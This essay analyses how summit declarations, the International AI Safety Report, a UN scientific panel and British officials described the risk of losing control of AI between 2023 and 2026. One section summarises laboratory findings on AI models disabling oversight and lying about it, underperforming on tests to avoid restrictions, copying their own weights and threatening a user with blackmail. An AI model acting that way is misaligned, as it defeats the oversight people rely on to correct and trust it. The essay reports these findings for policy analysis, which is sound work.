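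They added that they were "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and where AI may amplify disinformation. In these fields, governments mainly worry about hostile people. Cybersecurity also matters for loss of control, because a system that is good at hacking would be harder to contain. But the passage expresses worry most openly about fields that a government concerned only about criminals and terrorists would also have chosen.

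The governments made their strongest claim when they affirmed the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They did so in their own name, whereas British officials had relied on "many experts" the week before. They therefore agreed that AI could cause an unintended catastrophe. This could be a loss of control, but it could also be an ordinary failure, such as faulty software that brings down a power grid. Even so, the word "catastrophic" stayed in the text, although an official who thought the whole subject was science fiction had an obvious reason to ask for its removal.

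Journalists disagreed about what the governments had emphasised. The New York Times put the warning of catastrophic harm in its headline, *Global Leaders Warn A.I. Could Cause ‘Catastrophic’ Harm* (2023). Fortune (2023) pointed to the long list of present-day concerns, such as bias and privacy, and contrasted them with "more arcane fears" about a rogue AI. Both readings are fair, since the governments had included both kinds of concern.

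The second mention of control comes in a passage about companies. The governments encouraged, but did not require, "all relevant actors" to be open about their plans for dealing with harmful capabilities, in particular "to prevent misuse and issues of control". This passage has "and" where the first mention had "or", so it treats control problems as something to prevent in their own right.

### How the wording changed before the summit

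British officials had used plainer language in their own documents. *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) named "loss of control risks" as one of the summit's two areas of focus, alongside misuse. The officials also tried to get more explicit wording into the declaration. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, reported on a draft dated 16 October that Britain had circulated to attending countries. The passages they quoted differ from the final text in several places.

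| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the risks | "The most significant of these risks arise from" | "Substantial risks may arise from" |
| Control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Catastrophe | harm from "the most dangerous capabilities" | harm from "the most significant capabilities" |
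| Developers' systems | "potentially dangerous" | "potentially harmful" |

The word "dangerous" occurs four times in the quoted passages and nowhere in the final declaration. More importantly, the final declaration no longer mentions AI systems that may seek influence. That phrase described active loss of control in terms very close to the discussion paper's. Nothing in the sentence the governments signed suggests that an AI system might act of its own accord.

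We don't know who asked for the change or why, because no drafting history is public beyond this leak and some European paperwork. A government that didn't believe in active loss of control may have struck it out. A scientific adviser may have objected that "seek" attributes motives to software. Or British officials may have softened the wording before anybody complained, because they wanted as many signatures as possible.

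The leak shows that Britain wasn't alone in raising the subject. According to Milligan and Deutsch, the European Commission wanted any agreed approach to fit the EU's own legislation and to consider misuse in cyber-attacks and loss of control of advanced systems. This counts against the idea that every other government went along with the subject only to please Britain. It is weaker evidence that the Commission was worried, since officials negotiating an EU law on AI would want an international text to match it whatever they thought of the risk.

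European documents also show how early the wording was settled. An entry in the Austrian parliament's database, the Council of the European Union's *Commission's intention to coordinate the Member States' positions* (2023), records a restricted document of 25 October that contains the "final version of the communiqué". On 26 October, the day after the EU received that version, Sunak was still saying that Britain would "push hard to agree" a first international statement on the risks, according to Webjosh's *Rishi Sunak calls for joint global stand on AI safety*. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2023) records that all the member states' delegations had approved the final version by the afternoon of 30 October.

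So the debates at Bletchley can't have had much influence on the declaration. The published risk papers can't have either, because they came out on the same day as that final version, although British officials may have shown them to other governments privately beforehand. Whatever persuaded governments to accept the sentence on control probably came up during the weeks of negotiation in October, for which there is almost no public evidence.

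### What Britain said the others had agreed

After the declaration was published, British officials could again choose their wording without anyone else's agreement. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reported that participants had recognised potential harms from "misuse, loss of control, and the potential for leaps in capability" as particularly pressing. It used "loss of control" where the declaration had used "issues of control", and described as pressing a risk that the declaration had said may arise. Ministers gave the UK Parliament the same account in almost the same words.

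The participants in that sentence included company executives, academics and campaigners as well as governments. About 150 people attended, and only the chair had to approve the summary. British officials did record disagreement in it, writing that participants had "a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised" and that some suggested AI's effects on society might themselves be an urgent threat to democracy and human rights.

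The summit also had a session on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo. The session notes in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) begin by describing AI systems at the time as fairly easy to control, because they needed human prompts, usually failed at long plans and could do little in the real world. It was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would "substantially evade human oversight and control". But there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future AI that was misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled.

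Those last words come almost unchanged from the annex that the British Government Office for Science had published a week earlier. The participants may have read the annex and agreed with it, but it seems more likely that British officials drafted the notes, or at least supplied the phrase. In that case, the notes are poor evidence that the other participants had reached the same conclusion independently.

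The notes go much further on policy than the declaration does. They suggest that tighter restrictions on, "or potentially even a pause in, some aspects" of frontier AI development may be suitable. Britain published the notes as chair of the summit and stated that they weren't a British policy document, so no government had to answer for this suggestion. In another session, on the effects of AI on society, participants described what known AI systems do to democracy and civil rights as an "existential threat". People who agreed that AI posed an existential threat could therefore have meant very different things.

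Sunak went further than either set of notes. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he listed the risks that Britain had studied, ending with "losing control of AI completely". He then said that every country at the summit, including the United States and China, had signed a statement about "the nature of all those risks", but they hadn't signed anything about losing control completely. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) more accurately describes the two countries' signatures as an acknowledgement that advanced AI could cause serious harm.

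British officials fairly consistently used plain language when they wrote the text themselves and accepted vaguer language when others had to agree. Self-interest might explain this, since Sunak stood to gain if other countries appeared to share his most dramatic concern. Britain was the host, so courtesy towards a host can't explain it.

### What the signatories took on

The governments promised to keep cooperating to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and "respective risk-based policies" in each country, which could differ with national circumstances. They also agreed to support a network of scientific research, continue an inclusive global dialogue and meet again in 2024.

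The signatories didn't commit any money, set a deadline for legislation or give anyone the right to inspect anything. The EU formally classed the declaration as a non-binding instrument. As in the worked example at the start, signing such a document is weak evidence that a country believed loss of control was a real risk, because a country that thought the idea was absurd would have attracted more attention by refusing than by signing.

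Some countries agreed to a little more on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, and companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. China isn't on the list. According to the chair's summary, the countries agreed to develop state-led testing and safety research, depending on their circumstances, and the companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. These commitments are better evidence of concern about frontier AI, because testing takes staff and money and companies might resent it. But a government that cared only about bioweapons would want the same tests, so the agreement doesn't reveal much about concern over loss of control in particular.

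At the end of the summit, Sunak told reporters that the agreements showed "the political will and the capability to control this technology" (Kinnard, 2023). The agreements may have shown some political will, but his own officials had said a week earlier that it was unsettled whether anyone would be able to control much more capable systems.

### What the other delegations talked about

The visiting politicians mostly spoke about other subjects. Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, spoke at the US embassy in London on the first day of the summit. She accepted that AI might endanger humanity's existence, but her examples were cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons, both forms of misuse. She then turned to present harms, and asked whether it isn't existential for an old man when he loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm. At Bletchley, the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo,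 announced an American AI safety institute.

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, stressed that all countries, whatever their size, have an equal right to develop and use AI. Table.Media's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) summed up China's position in its headline as a wish to "collaborate on rules for AI". Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued for independent scientists to evaluate AI, common testing standards and a system for reporting serious incidents.

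A politician with ten minutes to speak talks about what matters most to her government, so these speeches show priorities but not how likely anyone thought loss of control was. Harris could have thought it had a 2% chance of happening and still decided that American voters cared more about health insurance. Von der Leyen's proposals would help with an AI system that was escaping control, but also with many other failures. Still, the speeches fit the declaration, in which control is one item among many. If the American or Chinese government was privately alarmed about loss of control, it did not say so at the summit.

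### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The summit series continued under new hosts, so the later statements offer a test of whether governments had mentioned control only to please Britain. If they had, the wording should have weakened or disappeared once Britain was no longer in charge.

After Bletchley, the wording on loss of control at first became stronger. South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit together in May 2024. It produced two main texts, but the leaders' declaration, published by the UK government as the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), does not mention loss of control. It refers only to "the broad range of risks from AI", notes companies' voluntary safety commitments and supports efforts to create or expand government safety institutes. Ten countries and the EU signed it, the same parties that had agreed to the testing plan at Bletchley.

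A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised that severe risks could come from an AI system's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", including through manipulation, deception and "autonomous replication and adaptation" without human approval. They also acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of highly autonomous systems and called for more empirical data.

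The Seoul ministers' statement contains the most explicit language on control in any of the summit texts. Its phrase "capability or propensity" matches the two requirements for active loss of control in the British discussion paper. The ministers also covered the subject in a separate paragraph from chemical and biological weapons. A government that believed only in the risk of misuse could sign the key sentence at Bletchley, but in Seoul its minister would have had to endorse a whole paragraph that she thought was wrong, or at least pointless. The wording is still heavily hedged, with risks that "could be posed by" a "potential" capability.

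Twenty-five of the 28 Bletchley countries signed the ministerial statement, as did Mexico and New Zealand, which weren't part of the Bletchley group. China, Brazil and Ireland didn't sign individually, although Ireland is a member of the EU. We can't tell whether China stayed away because of the paragraph on evading oversight, but its absence may have made that paragraph easier to agree on. EU governments, at least, had a chance to object. According to the Council of the European Union's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024), their delegations sent written comments on the drafts, and the organisers' final versions reflected the feedback.

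The ministers also made a plan, which outsiders could check, to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which a model's risk would be severe. They aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) treated this as the main news, and noted that severe risk included models that find ways to evade human oversight.

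The joint statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 set no such thresholds. The version sent to governments for adoption, in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), doesn't contain the words "control", "frontier", "misuse" or "catastrophic". It is mainly about access to AI, jobs, energy use and avoiding market concentration. Only a short paragraph covers trust and safety. In it, the governments called the Bletchley and Seoul summits "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The risks they promised to keep working on were those to "information integrity".

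The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) reported that 58 countries signed at first, including China, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* later reported 64 signatories. The United States and Britain refused. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. That explanation is compatible with a concern about loss of control, but doesn't mention it.

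India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026, the first in the Global South (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Nine days before the declaration's date, EU delegations received a revised draft (Council of the European Union, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). Its section on "Secure and Trusted AI" does not mention AI evading human control. The draft's preamble is nearly identical to the opening of the adopted text (Government of India, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026).

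At Bletchley, the governments wrote that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". The corresponding phrase in the New Delhi draft, "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", no longer mentions risks or urgency. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the roughly three-page document. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives the final count of supporters as 89 countries and the EU. They included the United States, China and Britain, according to Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

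| Text | Parties | What it contains on control |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "unintended issues of control" |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | nothing |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | AI systems that evade human oversight, deceive or replicate |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | about 60 countries and organisations, without the UK and US | nothing, apart from praise for the earlier summits |
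| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 89 countries and the EU | nothing in the revised draft |

### Does the fading wording show courtesy?

There is a good case that the host influenced the summit statements' language on control. That language was strongest when Britain was host or co-host, and it disappeared at the Paris summit, the first that Britain didn't help to run. The evidence hadn't become more reassuring in the meantime. The first full edition of the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley came out just before the Paris summit and treated loss of control as an open question that experts took seriously, so the science gave governments no reason to drop the subject.

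As a guest in Seoul, India's minister signed the paragraph on AI evading human oversight. India then co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the one in New Delhi, and neither summit produced any such language. A host's silence is more informative than a guest's, because a host circulates the drafts and sets the agenda, while a guest may have lost an argument over the text. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes India as having broadened the focus from frontier risks to AI's role in development. France also signed in Seoul, then left the subject out when it hosted in Paris. At the least, neither government cared enough about loss of control to use its influence as host on the subject.

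That is a conclusion about priorities, though, and policymakers can believe in a danger without making it a priority. An Indian official might think there is a small chance of losing control of AI, but that only American and Chinese companies could cause or prevent it. She could then sensibly say nothing about it at India's summit if she thought the summit should deal with things India can change.

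Silence is also weak evidence because it is common among both believers and non-believers. In the invented example, 30 of 100 governments believe in the danger. If 80% of the believers and 95% of the rest would accept a summit text that leaves it out, 24 believers and about 67 non-believers would sign. An observer should then lower the estimated probability that a signatory believes in the danger only slightly, from 30% to about 26%.

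Britain, for example, endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, and within weeks its AI minister told Parliament that many experts take loss of control seriously and described the research the government funds on it. Anyone who inferred the British government's beliefs from the declaration would have been wrong, or at least would have missed most of the available evidence.

The number of signatories might also explain part of the change, but not all of it. A text that needs the approval of 89 countries is likely to face more objections than one that needs 28, and the Trump administration, which had refused to sign in Paris, accepted the New Delhi text. But the Seoul leaders' declaration had only 11 parties, most of them close allies, and it left out control, which 28 countries including China had agreed to include in some form at Bletchley. The purpose of each text seems to have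 mattered more. Leaders in Seoul wanted a short statement of principles and left the details to their ministers, and the hosts in Paris and New Delhi wanted to talk about access and growth.

Finally, discussion of loss of control may have moved from summit statements to a scientific report. Before Bletchley, Britain had proposed a regular report in which scientists would summarise the research on AI safety, and the countries at the summit agreed to support it. A diplomat in 2025 could reasonably have thought that scientists were now dealing with loss of control in a document of several hundred pages, and that one more negotiated sentence would add nothing. This would be a practical form of deference to scientific uncertainty. But neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi draft mentions the scientific report, which counts against this explanation. In Seoul, the ministers had noted the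 publication of its interim version and resolved to work together on future reports.

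## The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, governments agreed to support a scientific report on AI safety. A minister who is asked about loss of control can now repeat what the report's more than one hundred experts concluded, without needing an opinion of her own. About thirty governments helped to set up the report, but they don't approve its text, so it reveals much less about their beliefs than their involvement suggests.

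### Who decides on the wording

Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the report. According to the UK government (2025), AISI hosts the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a permanent home for it. The rules for the first edition are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short document of principles and procedures:

1. Bengio chooses the writers and a group of senior advisers.
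2. Each country that attended the Bletchley summit nominates one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice and comments on drafts.
3. The secretariat collates the panel's comments, then works with Bengio to reach a consensus.
4. If they can't reach one, Bengio decides. His authority covers the scope, the writers and the content, "including wording in the final version".
5. Panel members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

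A government can therefore suggest a change through its nominee, but it can't insist on one. Governments also don't have to approve or endorse the final report. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues state that the panel gave "technical feedback only" and that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

Not all the nominees are independent of their governments. More than half of the national nominees in the *International AI Safety Report*'s July 2025 panel list worked for ministries or government agencies, including a deputy general counsel at the US Commerce Department. Others were professors, and Japan's nominee was the chief technology officer of Sony. Even a nominee with close ties to the state may want something the government hasn't done. Germany's nominee, Antonio Krüger, runs the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI).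 In DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published*, he called for a German AI safety institute and said that other major AI nations were a step ahead.

The British government is more closely involved in the report than any other government. It owns the copyright, nine AISI staff worked in the secretariat for the 2026 edition, and under the original rules the secretariat's tasks included advising Bengio on making the text suitable for policymakers. None of this let British officials overrule him. Their choice of him as chair is better evidence of their beliefs, because he had already warned publicly about catastrophic loss of control, and a government that wanted scientists to dismiss the subject would have had little reason to pick him.

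The rules also limited how far Bengio could push his own opinion. They required the writers to state where experts agree and to explain "where and why" they don't. An official who repeats that experts disagree about loss of control is therefore passing on something the writers had to report. Arvind Narayanan, one of the sceptics who had reviewed the British discussion paper, was among the senior advisers in 2026.

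### What approval by governments would add

When the UK government announced the principles, it said that best practice at bodies such as the IPCC had inspired them. At the IPCC, however, government delegations meet to approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus, and this is the difference that matters most for inferring what governments believe. Scientists write the long chapters and attend the meeting to make sure that the summary stays faithful to them.

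Every delegation in the room has accepted each sentence in an IPCC summary, or at least decided not to block it. A government that later denies one of those sentences contradicts a text it approved. Its approval is still weak evidence of what its ministers privately think, for the same reasons as with the Bletchley Declaration. But the delegates had to consider the claim, and the scientists could stop them from agreeing on something the research doesn't support.

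Line-by-line approval lets a delegation have an awkward finding softened or left out, so the summary may understate what the scientists think. Governments did not approve Bengio's report this way, so readers can take its statement that some experts think human extinction is plausible as a fairly direct account of expert opinion. But they can't tell from it whether the Brazilian or Saudi government agrees.

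A footnote recording a nominee's dissent would reveal a little more about policymakers' beliefs, but the chapter on loss of control in the 2026 edition doesn't contain one. Its absence is only weak evidence that the nominees agreed, because a nominee whose government isn't bound by the text has little reason to object to it.

### What the 2026 chapter argues

The main chapter in the 2026 edition is about active loss of control. Bengio and colleagues mention the passive form in a footnote and discuss similar scenarios in a chapter on human autonomy. An official who cites their findings on "loss of control" is therefore citing findings about the active form, even if she means the passive one.

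The International AI Safety Report sets out three conditions for losing control. AI systems would need the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. British officials had made a similar argument in their 2023 discussion paper, but by 2026 there were many more experiments to cite.

The capabilities include deceiving people, evading oversight, carrying out long plans and making copies of oneself. They also include situational awareness, such as a system's ability to recognise a test. The experts don't agree on which combination would be enough. The evidence was mixed:

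- Oversight: researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done.
- Situational awareness: OpenAI's o3 model sometimes wrote in its intermediate reasoning that a task might be a test. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of their capabilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.
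- Copying: in at least one laboratory study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights to new servers. But models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to get cloud computing.
- Long tasks: AI agents lost track of their progress and often failed to adapt to unexpected obstacles, although the length of the tasks they could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

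The oversight experiment is better evidence of capability than of propensity, because a model removing an obstacle is less surprising when researchers have told it to pursue a goal at all costs. The International AI Safety Report describes the evidence carefully, saying that researchers saw rudimentary forms of these behaviours in specific laboratory settings, and that the models typically failed in basic ways or were caught.

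The International AI Safety Report states that a person might deliberately direct an AI system to undermine control, but that misalignment is the more common concern. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct but did not improve the answers. An early version of a leading chatbot also told a user that it could blackmail and "ruin" them. The report does not claim that this unintended behavior foreshadows anything worse.

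An AI's opportunity to escape human control depends on how important the surrounding systems are, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. An agent that manages cloud servers, for example, has more ways to copy itself than a customer-service chatbot does. The International AI Safety Report predicts that competition will push companies to give AI systems more access and spend less on safeguards.

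The International AI Safety Report concludes that current systems show early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. It uses evidence published before December 2025, so "current" means the systems of 2025. AI capabilities change quickly, so an official who repeats this conclusion much later is relying on old evidence.

The International AI Safety Report says that "expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly". Sceptics argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that people will detect dangerous behaviour and stop it. Others think loss of control is likely enough to deserve attention, given how severe the outcome could be. According to the report, the two sides disagree mainly about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Researchers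 can investigate all three questions, so the disagreement could narrow with more evidence.

### How the wording changed

The writers became more specific about the danger between 2024 and 2026, but they didn't settle on how likely it is.

| Edition | Expert opinion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | "a subset of researchers" think the risk deserves consideration; its likelihood is "highly contentious" | little research that assesses the risk |
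| First full report, January 2025 | some researchers argue that severe loss of control could lead to human marginalisation or extinction | routes to catastrophe laid out only "in broad strokes" |
| Second report, February 2026 | opinion "varies greatly", from implausible to likely enough to merit attention | early signs of relevant capabilities, mostly in laboratories |

Some of the early change had nothing to do with new evidence. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) mentioned the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI but noted that it didn't explicitly refer to loss of control. The first full *International AI Safety Report* cited the same statement and said that loss of control was "among the concerns" that had led people to sign it. The writers may have learned more about what the signatories meant, or worried less about overstating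 the point.

Both earlier editions of the International AI Safety Report noted that losing control wouldn't necessarily be catastrophic. The January 2025 edition added a comparison with computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. The 2026 chapter instead focuses on severe scenarios in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. An official who switches from using the 2025 edition to using the 2026 one could therefore seem more alarmed partly because "loss of control" now has a narrower meaning.

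Bengio's team also published two short updates between the full reports, one on capabilities and their implications for risk in October 2025 and one on technical safeguards in November. The February 2026 report cited new evidence that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes that let them score highly without doing the intended task.

This evidence shows that tests are less informative than people had hoped, though it doesn't directly show that loss of control is more likely. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, so the International AI Safety Report warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before a model's release. The report still considered the evidence insufficient to determine whether today's capabilities and tendencies would grow into a loss of control.

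An official who simply defers to the report should therefore have become more worried about testing while continuing to say that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. The British minister's standard line, that "many experts" take the possibility seriously, fits this fairly well, since experts still disagreed when the new edition came out and he kept using the line. But "many" is a little stronger than the report's "some", so he or his officials were not just copying the text.

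### The countries behind the 2026 edition

Bengio and colleagues write that 29 countries, the EU, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the United Nations each nominated a panel member for the second edition. The countries included China, India, France, Saudi Arabia and Britain. The United States is the only country on the July 2025 panel list that is missing from the February 2026 list. Bengio confirmed that the US had declined to support the new edition.

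The other countries each nominated an adviser and let the writers name them as participants. Accounts of the report often say that these countries "backed" it, which is accurate in that sense but doesn't mean that China or India endorsed the chapter on loss of control.

The American absence is also hard to interpret. A government could refuse because it thinks the risks are exaggerated, because it dislikes international bodies, or because it expects the findings to help people who want regulation. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon still helped to write the report, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers. That same month, the United States accepted the New Delhi declaration, a non-binding text about access and growth, but stayed out of the report, a non-binding scientific review of risks. This suggests that it didn't object to international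 statements on AI in general.

Two ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition, the only parts in which governments speak for themselves, and neither mentioned loss of control. Britain's Kanishka Narayan wrote that a shared understanding of AI's capabilities would "build trust, enable adoption" and lead to prosperity. He didn't use the word "risk". India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called safety and security critical priorities and drew attention to "if-then" commitments, which specify in advance what a developer will do if a model shows a dangerous capability.

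Narayan had told Parliament two months earlier that the subject warranted close attention, so his silence in the foreword can't mean that he thought it was nonsense. The foreword introduced a report that India was about to showcase at a summit on the impact of AI. Politeness to the host would explain his choice of topic better than a change of mind would.

### The United Nations panel

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a second scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to the United Nations, the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 from a list recommended by the secretary-general, António Guterres. Member states thus had a vote on the panel's membership but not on the content of its reports.

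Governments could have chosen otherwise. To encourage political support, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an advisory council that could amend the language of the panel's report and approve the final version, by a two-thirds majority if necessary. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments couldn't agree on detailed principles for the panel and adopted a vague resolution instead. This left the scientists with more freedom. Governments also wanted the UN itself to provide only administrative and logistical support.

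The panel published its first findings in July 2026 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. The panel members wrote in a personal capacity and stated that the report doesn't represent the views of the UN or any government. They affirmed broad agreement with the findings, though not with every point. Their mandate excludes military AI, so the report doesn't cover human control over weapons.

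They were blunter about loss of control than Bengio's team had been in February. They wrote that as AI systems gain more freedom to act, "the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents grows significantly", and that current oversight can't adequately manage this risk. They added that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that evidence of AI agents violating their instructions is accumulating. They made these claims themselves instead of attributing them to "some experts".

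Part of the difference comes from definitions. Losing control of one agent can be a small, temporary failure, such as an agent deleting the wrong files before someone stops it, and the February report's stricter definition would exclude such a case. "Grows significantly" also describes an increase without giving a level, so a reader who initially put the risk at one in a million and a reader who put it at one in ten could both accept the phrase.

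The reports aren't independent of each other either. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, several panel members also contributed to or advised on his report, and the panel cites that report on alignment and on the problem of making policy before the evidence is in. An official who says that two international scientific bodies have warned about loss of control is correct, but the second warning adds less than it would if different people had reached it from different evidence.

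Unlike the panel, Guterres can speak as head of the UN, and he has used both cautious and urgent language. In February he called for "less hype, less fear" and said the panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality", according to AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026). By July, in a statement published by the United Nations (2026), he was urging leaders to act "without delay" because the consequences of waiting were getting worse.

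### Learning or waiting

A government may commission a scientific report to learn the answer to a question or to avoid taking a position on it. For the first year or two, outsiders can't tell which motive it has, because officials say they are waiting for the science in either case.

The clearest sign that a government is using scientific reports to decide what to do, rather than to delay deciding, would be a trigger, meaning a finding it names in advance together with what it will do if scientists report it. A government that keeps asking for reports but never discusses what it would do in response may be putting the decision off.

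The governments that met at Bletchley commissioned the report without saying what findings would lead them to act. The scientists who wrote it couldn't easily say so either, because the report's rules forbid policy recommendations. The Paris statement didn't include the thresholds for severe risk that ministers had planned in Seoul. Britain's ministers wanted a mature understanding before legislating, but didn't say how anyone would recognise it.

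A minister could reasonably refuse, on scientific grounds, to tie a law to a threshold that nobody knows how to measure. Bengio and colleagues write that it remains difficult to say at what point a model becomes likely enough to undermine control that precautions should be mandatory. Even with agreed thresholds, capabilities may interact in ways that make it hard to tell whether a model has crossed them.

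But twelve companies faced the same difficulty and still published or updated frameworks in 2025 that describe how they will manage risks as their models become more capable. The United Nations panel objects that the developers define their own thresholds and nobody outside verifies them. That is a good reason to distrust the frameworks, but they still show that a conditional commitment doesn't have to wait for settled science. A government could start with a crude trigger, such as a confirmed case of a model copying itself outside its developer's computers and resisting removal, and refine it later.

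Spending is another sign of whether a government wants to learn about loss of control. The 2026 report lists missing evidence, including detailed accounts of how loss of control might happen and estimates of how uncertain the forecasts are. A government that wants to learn has reason to pay for research that fills these gaps. Britain funds research on control and alignment, which is some evidence that its interest is sincere. Nominating a panel member costs almost nothing, so it doesn't distinguish a curious government from one that is stalling.

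An official who cites expert disagreement as a reason to do nothing accepts the scientists' uncertainty about the odds of losing control, but not their warnings about when to prepare. Bengio's team wrote that managing the risk "could require substantial advance preparation despite existing uncertainties", and the UN panel warned that conclusive evidence might arrive too late to be useful. Bengio's team also warned that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, which partly supports the official's position, but her case would be more convincing if she said what she was waiting to find out. The UN panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, so governments have time to say beforehand what finding would change their policy.

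## British warnings from MI5 in 2025 to the prime minister in November 2026

The British government's own statements show more clearly than the summit texts whether official wording follows the evidence. From February 2025 to November 2026 the same party was in power, AISI kept testing new models, and no foreign government had a say in the wording. For much of that time ministers attributed the worry about loss of control to experts. In November 2026 the prime minister read MPs a warning that his own officials had written in the first person.

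### A new name for the institute

In February 2025, a few days after Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He also said, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". The institute had begun studying loss of control as a safety issue, so the new name could look like a retreat from the subject.

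Kyle's account of what AISI would study suggests that he did not think loss of control was fanciful. He named chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and how AI "could undermine human control", and said its scientists would not study freedom of speech or decisions about what counts as bias, among other subjects. He kept loss of control on a deliberately short list, when he could easily have left it out of a speech against doomsayers.

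Near the end, in his strongest words, he said that losing oversight and control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". He didn't hedge this or attribute it to anyone, but it is a claim about severity, and someone who thinks loss of control is impossible can still agree that it would be catastrophic. On likelihood, he relied on Bengio's report, which he took as a warning to "consider the possibility" of risks from the models themselves. He added that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks.

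Kyle announced new measures on other dangers but none on loss of control. A team on criminal misuse would work with the Home Office, and the defence ministry's laboratory would help AISI assess scientific capabilities that could serve both research and weapons. He also assured companies that testing was not "a barrier to market access". In a letter to Parliament, he repeated the speech's passage about risks from the models themselves, then went straight on to promise further updates, without the lines on catastrophe that follow the passage in the speech.

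### McCallum's threat update

In his annual public update on threats to Britain on 16 October 2025, the director general of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, raised the prospect of autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". The House of Lords Library reproduced the passage. He called these "potential future risks" without saying that they would happen. He also said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" and described himself as, on the whole, a tech optimist.

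McCallum's remarks up to this point are compatible with almost any estimate of the odds, but he went on to say that it "would be reckless to ignore" AI's potential to cause harm. People don't usually call it reckless to ignore a one-in-a-billion chance, so he implied that the chance and the damage together were large enough to deserve preparation. He presented this as his own judgement and didn't cite any experts.

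McCallum also addressed a problem in the British security assessment of October 2023, which had counted something as a threat only if it involved "an actor with intent". He said AI might never "mean" harm but could still cause it. MI5 mostly investigates people who do mean harm, so he was broadening the usual idea of a threat to include AI.

There is some reason to suspect his motives, because a security service can gain money and staff when people believe threats are growing. But he could have made that case without being mocked by talking only about terrorists and hostile states that use AI. Self-interest explains why an intelligence chief would mention AI better than why he would mention AI escaping control.

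It is less clear what the services were doing about it. McCallum said people would expect MI5, GCHQ and AISI to be "thinking deeply" about the defence of the country in the years ahead, then ended with "We're on the case." He was describing thinking and didn't mention a team, a budget or a plan. Outsiders can't inspect what MI5 and GCHQ do.

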